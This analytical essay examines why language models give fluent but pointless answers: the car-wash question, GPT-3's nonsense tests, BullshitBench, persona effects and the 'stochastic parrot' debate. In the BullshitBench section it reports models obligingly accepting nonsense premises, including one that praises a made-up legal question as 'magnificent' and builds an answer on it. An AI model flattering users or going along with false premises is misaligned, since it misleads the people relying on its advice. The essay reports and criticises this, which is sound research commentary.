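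The reader who took the last line as addressed to the audience is right that a model would misunderstand fiction if it counted its own readers among the victims of a fictional apocalypse. But the line doesn't read much like an address to the audience. It refers to "those who heard his story", in the past tense, where a moral would more naturally refer to "us" or to anyone who hears the tale. Perhaps nothing in the model ever determined where these listeners live, just as nothing determines the object in twenty questions until the model names one.

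A good fable writer would notice the contradiction and could easily remove it while keeping both the apocalypse and the moral. The narrator might tell the listeners that only they remember Harold, since nobody in his world survived. So writing a fable doesn't require the contradiction. Someone who thinks the genre explains the error could reply that the web contains far more careless fables than careful ones, and that Marcello never asked for a careful one. If that is right, asking for a story by a meticulous author should make such endings rarer.

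In his chess test, Marcello named two famous players so that ChatGPT would write a game record instead of commentary. ChatGPT got the style right but the moves wrong. Imitating a grandmaster's game requires the ability to follow the position, and a role can't give the model an ability it lacks.

A style can still help by leading the model to describe the relevant facts in more detail. Marcello suspects this is why "let's think things through step by step" often works.

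### "Yo be real"

An early demonstration in 2020 suggested the role mattered a great deal. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts how Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3, which lacked the post-training of later chatbots. The model could name past presidents, but it also answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that GPT-3 was completing a text about an AI, so the text had to make clear what that AI could do. He added an introduction about a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" to the question about bonks.

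The blog post tested the idea with a longer list of examples. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed one about how to calculate the volume of a square, which people might also answer without noticing the mistake.

GPT-3 also accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions and wrongly rejected the other seven. Subtracting its rejection rate for sensible questions (7/36) from its rejection rate for nonsense (14/15) gives a selectivity of about 0.74. Most of the seven were questions that nobody could reasonably expect it to answer, such as one asking for the password to Larry Page's email. Leaving those out raises the selectivity to about 0.86.

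GPT-3 did much worse when sensible questions resembled the nonsense in the prompt. One example in the prompt was a question about how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 then rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It rejected six of eight sensible questions that reworked the examples. It also rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this.

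The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) let GPT-3 reply "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer. It still replied "yo be real", the reply meant for nonsense, when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but meaningful. Davis concluded from his small sample that GPT-3 was probably doing better than chance but wasn't reliable.

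Permission to object changed GPT-3's answers, so its earlier replies to nonsense were poor evidence of what it could detect. But the permission didn't improve its grasp of situations. With the same prompt, GPT-3 answered yes when asked whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and whether a person can walk to Mars. These were among six questions that the blog post counts as sensible questions about impossible things, and GPT-3 got four of them wrong.

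### Was the car already there?

Today's chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, and an assistant tries to complete the task it receives. This role fits the cases in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* where a model noticed that a plan couldn't work and estimated its cost anyway. The role may also affect how a model interprets a question. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible, so a cooperative listener might imagine a situation where they are. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the user only wants to pick up some cleaning supplies. Walking would then be a reasonable answer to an oddly worded question.

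The newsletter post *The Car Wash Test* also uses Grice's theory of cooperative conversation, but argues the opposite. A speaker who mentions no special circumstances invites the listener to assume the usual ones, which here are that the user has the car and that it runs. The major tests state that the car needs washing, but the post concedes that one early version of the question, found on Reddit, was flawed because it asked only whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres from home.

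The idea that the car is already at the car wash also conflicts with the question it is supposed to make sense of. The question treats both walking and driving as possible, but a user whose car is already there would need a second car to drive. In the distance sweeps by Li and colleagues, the six models that preferred walking over short distances switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, which would be strange if their answers were based on the car already being there.

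A model might assign some probability to each place the car could be. If it would never recommend walking while the car is at home, its probability of answering "walk" can't exceed its probability that the car is already at the destination or that the trip has some other purpose. Qwen3-32B's odds of answering "walk" at 10 metres were about 130 to 1, or 99%. It would therefore have had to assign at least 99% probability to these unusual readings of a plain request.

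Rewording the question is a more direct test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* places the car wash 50 metres from the user's home, and the paper's sample answers from Gemini and DeepSeek still recommend walking. That wording implies that the car is at home but doesn't state it. The user profile in Jo's first study stated that the car was in the driveway. This probably helped, but 14 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 answers were still wrong.

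With the STAR prompt, which didn't mention the car's location, the model usually assumed the car still had to get there. One user reported that GPT-5.2 switched from walking to driving when told the car was at home. This was a single try, but GPT-5.2 had chosen walking all ten times in Wunderlich's test, so ambiguity may matter more for some models than others.

A few wrong answers fit the ambiguous reading. One reply in Jo's study told the user to walk and added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive". Jo takes this as a sign that the model expected the car to get there by itself, but someone who thought the car was already there might say the same thing. Such answers were fairly rare, though. When Jo asked how the car would get washed, the model usually switched to driving, although it could have replied that the car was already there. This is only modest evidence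 against the ambiguous reading, because an obliging assistant might change its answer in response to any challenge.

Li and colleagues designed CORE-100 to exclude ambiguous questions. Raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither", and a scenario was kept only if the raters agreed on the better action, no more than one abstained, and their average confidence was at least 3.5 out of 5. The models' answers were still wrong 27% of the time on questions where an object had to be present. Ambiguity therefore can't be the main explanation, although it may account for some of the failures on the viral question.

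### BullshitBench

BullshitBench (2026), a benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests whether an assistant objects to a bad question. Arena, whose website ranks AI models, published an analysis of the benchmark's second version, which contains 100 nonsense questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each uses real terminology and looks legitimate. Three language models grade every answer as clear pushback, partial recognition, or acceptance of the nonsense, and their grades match about 80% of the time.

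Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate of clear pushback on nonsense prompts ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude models took the top 11 places. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

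General ability doesn't explain this ranking very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on CORE-100, but it scored 37% here, down from 48% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to detect nonsense and that this ability doesn't simply come with size or reasoning. Another interpretation is that some developers have trained an assistant character that is more willing to contradict the user.

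Arena also found that more reasoning didn't reliably help and reduced pushback in several model families. Arena suggests this may be because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so extra thinking goes into constructing an answer. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the published answers, compared 25 pairs of reasoning settings for the same model. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average change was +0.04 for the Claude models and −0.04 for the others. The effect was small apart from a few larger drops, such as an average of −0.27 for Moonshot's Kimi models.

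The critique's main complaint is that the benchmark rewards a particular manner of refusing. An answer that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then gives advice scores zero under the grading instructions. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it zero, the same score as an answer that didn't mention the problem at all.

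Answers like this could be fairly common. In the critique, a search of the 3,242 failed answers for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194, or 6%. But the same search matched only about a third of the answers with clear pushback. If it also matched only a third of the failed answers that recognised the problem, their true share would be about 18%.

This is a fair objection to calling the score a "detection rate", as some of the benchmark's charts do. The objection matters less to a user who wants to know whether a chatbot will warn them, which is legitimate to measure even according to the critique. Someone who receives a confident scoring system for a made-up legal concept may well use it, whatever the model noted in passing.

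The critique also attributes part of the harm from reasoning to length. Reasoning made most non-Claude models' answers longer, and a longer answer can bury an objection under advice. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for only about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in score changes.

One example is hard to explain by length. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro dismissed a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and built an answer from several theories of persuasion. The critique describes this as a deeper understanding that the grading failed to credit. It looks more like the model took on the role of an obliging consultant. The facts and the question were the same both times, so the model was able to reject the premise but didn't when it used reasoning.

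BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The small test of GPT-3 in 2020 was better in this respect.

A model that readily challenges users can also fail the car-wash problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 74% on BullshitBench, yet it recommended walking all ten times in Wunderlich's test. Its role evidently allows it to challenge the user, but it seems not to have detected anything to challenge in the car-wash question.

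### Changing only the role or the format

Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of a role, because the models differ in other ways too. It is better to ask the same model the same question with and without the role. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a model given a relevant expert persona, such as an expert in mathematics for a mathematical task, should be at least as accurate as it is without a persona. The expert adviser in Jo's first study meets this standard, but only because Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without the role and couldn't do worse with it.

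In Jo's second study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a job candidate under instructions that differed only in the candidate's biography. It recommended driving in none of 20 tries when the candidate was applying to Anthropic and in 6 of 20 when applying to OpenAI. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Neither biography had anything to do with washing a car, yet some detail about the character seems to have affected the answer. Jo suggests, though this is a guess, that the Anthropic biography contained more material suited to an interview and so drew the model further into the role.

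A request for a franker tone didn't prevent the failures. The candidate's instructions included "Never cheerleader" and a reminder to acknowledge tradeoffs honestly, but the model recommended walking in 34 of the 40 tries. These were among many instructions, including a limit on length, so Jo's results don't show the effect of frankness alone.

A prompt's format can also have large effects. Jo cites Sclar and others (2024), who found that small formatting changes could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and Mizrahi and others (2024), who found that rewording instructions can change which model performs better. Long prompts may also reduce performance merely by asking for many things at once. When Di Maio and Gozzi (2025) combined six language tasks in one prompt, performance fell by 39% for one small model and by only 4% for another. So when a model does badly with an elaborate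 role, the length of the instructions may matter more than the character they describe.

### Which errors disappear?

If the requested style or role causes an error, changing it while keeping the facts fixed should remove the error. Four of the experiments come close to this test:

| Case | What changed | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and the bonks in a quoit | Permission to reject nonsense, with examples | No | Yes |
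| Impossible requests where the model noticed but complied | A direct question in place of the task | 0% | 90–97% |
| Car wash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Car wash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a job candidate | A different biography | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The role can explain the error in the first two cases, because the model could recognise that something was wrong but its role favoured an answer anyway. The evidence from GPT-3 is weaker than it looks, because the examples that permitted it to object also showed it what nonsense looks like, and few of the questions were asked both with and without that permission. The impossible requests are better evidence, since the models had often mentioned the problem while they were still doing the task.

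The requested style or role mostly doesn't explain the error in the car wash problem. Giving the model an expert role made no difference, and a new biography corrected fewer than a third of the answers. STAR did much better, but it changed more than style because it required the model to work out what the task was.

Nobody seems to have tested whether genre explains the error in the Harold story. It would be easy to have a model write the same plot many times as a fable, a news report and a bare summary, and count how often somebody remembers the hero. A second set of stories would end with Harold's death but spare the world, so that people survive who could remember him. If genre alone determines the ending, his admirers will appear about equally often in both sets. If they are rarer when the world ends, the events of the story have some effect on the ending the model writes. If the bare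 summaries also have people remembering Harold after the world ends, the conventions of fables can't be the whole explanation.

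## Do these errors show that language models are "stochastic parrots"?

Errors like these often lead people to conclude that language models understand nothing and are just *stochastic parrots*. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper, but the argument behind it dates from 2020 and uses a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and write to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

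The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what the words refer to. But it can reply that the catapult is a great idea, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would be no help, since all it knows about bears and sticks is which words tend to appear near "bear" and "stick". They also gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and thought that none of its replies would have helped A survive.

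The story illustrates Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i). Here e is an expression, such as a sentence, and i is a *communicative intent*, something outside language that a speaker uses e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. A model trained only on text is given many e's and no i's, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the pairing. In lecture slides on the paper, Bender makes a similar point about babies, who need interaction and don't learn a language from television or radio alone.

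In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied this to large language models. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that if the result seems coherent, it is because readers are used to text by people who meant something, so they look for a meaning and supply it themselves. The sentence about Harold's admirers, for example, seems fine until the reader asks who they could be.

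### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean that it was trained on linguistic form alone, that it therefore has no access to meaning and intends nothing by what it writes, or that it can only recombine surface patterns from its training text. These claims are easy to confuse. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI debated whether chatbots really understand or are just data and calculations that simulate understanding, which mixes a question about meaning with one about how they work.

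We can't tell from an answer of "walk" how developers trained the model. Training methods are documented, though, and they have changed since 2020, because post-training now adds feedback from people and from programs. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its text came with other information that reflects what speakers intend. So the claim about training was close to true of GPT-3 but is not quite true of the chatbots that failed the car-wash question.

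Errors don't settle the claim about meaning either. By Bender and Koller's definition, the octopus doesn't grasp meaning even when its small talk is perfect, so good performance doesn't prove that a system does. An error would show that a system doesn't grasp meaning only if grasping it would have prevented the error, and people who grasp meaning make such errors too.

Errors can be evidence that a language model only recombines surface patterns, because such a system should fail when familiar wording points to the wrong answer, as it does with a trip of 50 metres. But this evidence is fairly weak, since a system with other abilities might not use them. A success can be stronger evidence against the claim that models are stochastic parrots, if surface patterns couldn't have produced the right answer.

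### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for successes of that kind. They test what they call the *strong stochastic parrot hypothesis*, which holds that fairly concrete regularities, such as which symbols tend to follow or occur near others, can explain everything a model does. They say people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply this, whether or not its inventors meant it.

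The researchers described invented languages to the models in plain English, gave no examples, and asked for stories or translations. The languages' rules conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, so a model that relied on those patterns would break the rules. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

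They used four models in five configurations: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, OLMo 2, and Llama 3. The Llama model had only been pretrained, which makes it the closest of the four to a pure next-token predictor. Each configuration produced 50 outputs per rule.

The three story prompts test whether a model merely repeats unusual letter pairs that appear in its prompt. The first asks for an ordinary English story. The second lists letter pairs that are rare in English but still asks for an English story. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of the output's letter pairs that are on the list.

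| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, story in English | Pairs listed, story in new language | How often the new-language story had more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.6% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 70.7% | 98% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.0% | 2.1% | 62.9% | 98% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.0% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 57% |

The last column compares each of the 50 new-language stories with each of the 50 English stories whose prompt listed the pairs, for a total of 2,500 comparisons. A result of 50% would mean no difference. For the first three rows, the researchers had removed extra text, such as explanations, from the output.

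Seeing the letters was therefore not enough to make most models use them. But this is the weakest of the three tests, because ordinary text contains many requests to use certain words or letters, followed by text that uses them. Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts differed in other ways.

The double-verb rules require an irrelevant second verb beside every main verb, marked with the ending -qw. A stricter version adds that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first and feel random. In English, verbs that occur close together usually have something to do with each other. The researchers measured how related the paired verbs were by *cosine similarity*, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two words:

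cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is close to 1 for closely related words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All five configurations produced some double verbs, and in all five the pairs were less similar under the stricter rule. A model has to use information about how two verbs are related in order to avoid pairing related ones. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly under the stricter rule, possibly because of this extra demand.

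The translation rules give the best evidence. One of them combines about 15 requirements. In the source language, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future, but in the target language -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so copying the endings would change every tense. All five configurations came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but this is weak evidence because an output that simply copied the source might do so too. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched an answer key exactly, which is more impressive. A guesser with an even chance of meeting each of 15 requirements would meet all of them about once in 33,000 tries (2¹⁵ = 32,768).

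A harder rule uses numbers and punctuation, so that the prompt and the correct answer share no characters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, the median output scored 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is false, even for models that have only been pretrained. The exact translations are good evidence against it for Qwen3 with reasoning. The evidence is much weaker for Llama 3, the only purely pretrained model they tested. It moved in the right direction on the double verbs and the easier translation, but its stories barely used the new language. The Othello and chess networks are better evidence about next-token prediction alone, because they had no post-training and researchers showed that some of them used an internal board.

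The researchers call their result an existence proof. It shows that some outputs require more than surface patterns, but they don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They examined only outputs, so they can't tell whether a model that failed a translation never represented the rule or couldn't express it in unfamiliar symbols. A copying error also reduced the variety of one set of story prompts, and the paper covers only some of the 14 rules the researchers are testing.

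The researchers' other main finding was that performance dropped sharply as the output looked less like ordinary text. This supports the stochastic parrot view, and they write that models can still act that way. They suspect that models are often limited less by a lack of knowledge than by poor control over which learned patterns determine the output. This fits the car-wash sweeps well, where the short distance usually outweighed the purpose of the errand.

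The hypothesis also depends on what counts as a pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, everything a model does is pattern matching. The claim about ability is then true, but it doesn't rule out anything a model might be able to do.

### Reasoning by imitation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the term "stochastic parrot" fit early language models but does not fit reasoning models. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from hearing itself speak, a reasoning model can use its own words to test and correct its steps. By imitating a person who thinks aloud, it solves problems that used to require thinking. They count this as reasoning, whether or not the model understands what it is doing, and compare it to the way people use a rule of thumb without knowing why it works.

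They concede a good deal to Bender, and still hold that models lack understanding, common sense and contact with the world, which makes their reasoning brittle. They also discuss Felin and Holweg's (2024) suggestion that systems without causal expectations confuse situations that merely look alike. This would explain the car-wash error, because the question looks like any other question about a short trip.

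Their definition of reasoning as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity" is open to challenge, because the two sides disagree about whether a language model has such a capacity. They also distinguish too sharply between reasoning models and earlier ones, given what the much simpler Othello networks could do. But their main point about ability doesn't depend on the definition. If a model can use its own output to reach answers it otherwise couldn't, "parrot" poorly describes what it can do.

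The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, and that a computer checked step by step. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection is about what mathematicians gain from the proof. Stitching words together haphazardly would not have produced a valid proof, whether or not anyone learns from it.

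### What the defenders reply

The best replies don't dispute such results. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Margaret Mitchell (2026), who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, explains the phrase as a warning to readers against concluding that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. The analogy has become contested enough that Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, closely rereads the original passage and often refers to Mitchell's account.

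The phrase "stochastic parrots" is a good warning against inferring too much from fluency. Someone who trusts the advice to walk because it is well written is making exactly this mistake. But the warning doesn't establish what models can do, and a computer-checked proof is a different kind of evidence of their abilities from a fluent paragraph.

Bender has widened the argument since 2021. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. On that view, one system's success is no reason to think better of another with the same label. This is sensible, but Claude models feature in both the Riemann proof and the car-wash failures, and all of them are language models, the subject of the 2021 paper.

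In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (September 2026), Gebru and Bender wrote that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they had looked. They also objected to talk of "rogue" models because it shifts responsibility from companies to their products. The article came out two months before the Riemann proof, so it can't be a reply to it. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, makes the related point that careless metaphors and humanlike descriptions can hide harms.

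In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Guest (2026) rejects both using the parrot metaphor to dismiss models and softening the criticism whenever models improve. Guest asks in what sense the models work and who is worse off for it. Used precisely, the metaphor is meant to specify what people give up when they hand over their thinking, and whether a model gets the car wash question right has little bearing on that.

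Critics of the phrase have the most trouble answering the argument that performance can't settle questions of meaning and intent. The octopus could have given good advice about the bear by luck, without knowing what a bear is. Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears, but its training text contains a great deal of such advice, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, challenges the underlying idea of meaning. Drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he argues that the meaning of most words lies in their relations to other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model needs to know how it relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words, and it can learn all of these relations from text. Borchmann also accepts Mańczak's exception that speakers must take the meanings of some words as self-evident,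 as mathematicians do with axioms, or all definitions would be circular. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus lacks these self-evident meanings. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether a model understands as people do, just as it is irrelevant whether a calculator does.

Weil retold the octopus story in a *New York* magazine profile of Bender. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a comment on that profile, Stephen Downes makes another objection, that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If human thought also takes place in a neural network, he argues, then it is stochastic too. That answers people who use "stochastic" as an insult, but it doesn't quite answer Bender and Koller, who object that the octopus never sees the islands. Human thought may well be probabilistic, but people can also see the things their words refer to.

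None of this is needed to explain the car-wash error. Even if models lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, that doesn't explain why they failed to use the relevant words they had. And if no performance could show that a model has meaning, as the reply about meaning implies, then a screenshot of a bad answer can't show that it lacks meaning.

### People miss the point too

Missing the point of a scenario doesn't prove that a language model understands nothing, because people also make mistakes about things they understand. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked participants how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 80% answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark, and they made the mistake even when they had read the question aloud. Hardly anybody makes this mistake when the question names Richard Nixon instead, because the wrong name has to be close enough to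 the right one to go unnoticed.

This *Moses illusion* also varies with how people read. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz (2008), 88% missed the error when the question was in a clear typeface and 53% missed it when the typeface was hard to read. The groups were small, and later research found no benefit from hard-to-read typefaces on short reasoning puzzles, so the effect may not be reliable. Either way, many people knew the fact they needed and answered without using it.

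The general explanation from Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) is that people often build an interpretation that is *good enough* for the task instead of working out everything a sentence means. People seldom misinterpret a sentence in which a dog bites a man, but they misinterpret "The dog was bitten by the man" about a quarter of the time. Their expectations about dogs and men override the grammar, much as a short distance overrides the purpose of an errand.

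Nobody concludes that these readers understand nothing, because they get so much else right. A calculation with invented numbers shows how right answers can outweigh misses. Suppose a parrot would miss a hidden constraint nine times in ten, and a system with patchy understanding would miss it four times in ten. Each miss multiplies the odds that the system is a parrot by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while each right answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Starting from even odds, three misses and two right answers give 2.25³ × (1/6)² = 0.32, or about 3 to 1 against the system being a parrot. A right answer counts for more than a miss because a parrot would seldom produce one. This assumes that the model hasn't memorised the answers and that each question is a fresh test, so ten runs of the viral question wouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

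Some tests have also overstated how well people do. Dentella and colleagues (2024) reported that language models did worse than people on short statements about who did what to whom. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice and Mary kisses both of them, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and the question together, and the other half couldn't look back at the statement once they saw the question.

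| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who couldn't reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |

The final version of *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) concludes that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. Whether it overestimated people depends on which group of people is the right comparison. Goldberg and colleagues prefer the group that couldn't reread the statements, because readers mostly reread when they have failed to understand. But a language model has the whole statement in its input while it answers, so the group that could reread seems closer to its situation. That group did better than GPT-4 but not as well as o1.

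The scoring also had problems. About 40% of the items involved kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return, and both the human participants and the weaker models did worse on these. Someone who assumes that Mary got a kiss back has understood the scene but answered a slightly different question. When Goldberg and colleagues rechecked the models' longer answers, they judged that the original study had scored 25% of them too harshly or wrongly.

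### Where human and model errors differ

Similar mistakes can have different causes. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the parrot paper) argues that AI doesn't think or reason as people do and discusses how to measure it better. The errors support her argument in several ways.

People's errors are often lapses that they would correct on a second look, as the gain from rereading suggests. Many models' errors on the car wash question were more consistent, since most of the models in Wunderlich's test never chose driving in ten tries. Some people in the Rapidata poll also chose walking, but nobody asked them ten times, and few would probably have kept choosing it.

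Readers and models also make different kinds of mistakes. With plot holes, people mostly missed real ones, while models often reported ones that didn't exist. A person who notices that a scenario is impossible will usually stop, but some models did the landscaper's calculations anyway.

People's circumstances also help them catch mistakes. Someone who walks to the car wash will realise by the time they arrive that they needed to bring the car, having lost about a minute. A chatbot receives no such feedback unless the user returns to point out the mistake.

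The most important difference between people and language models may be in which abilities go together. An adult who can write a clear page on the merits of walking and driving almost certainly knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. If that person seriously recommended walking there, it would be reasonable to wonder what else they had failed to understand. A model's fluency doesn't guarantee understanding, and one absurd answer from a model is weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same answer from a person would be.

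### What the parrot account gets right and wrong

The parrot account correctly predicts that fluent text can be false or senseless, and that readers tend not to notice. It also correctly predicts that many errors lean towards what people usually write, whether about short walks, fallen heroes or what "Ed thinks". In the invented languages, too, models did worse the further the output was from ordinary writing.

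Several results are hard to explain if models only recombine surface patterns. The best models change their answer when a single fact in a CORE-100 scenario changes, about as reliably as the human raters. Models have also produced exact translations into an invented language, and editing a disc on an Othello network's internal board changes its moves to fit a position that no game could reach. Even some of the failures fit that account poorly, such as when a model recognizes the point by objecting to the funnel but then does the sums anyway.

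The account also doesn't help predict which errors will occur. If it applies to one of the 53 language models in Wunderlich's test, it applies to all of them, yet five always chose driving. It doesn't explain why the same models miss a constraint far more often when an object has to be present than when a car isn't fit to drive. Whether a model recommends walking or driving, one can say afterwards that it copied what people write, about short trips in the first case and about car washes in the second.

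A statistical account of these errors is more useful if it predicts a pattern in advance, because researchers can test the prediction and use it to look for other errors. McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model trained on next-token prediction would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on a task where probability should make no difference. They had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.
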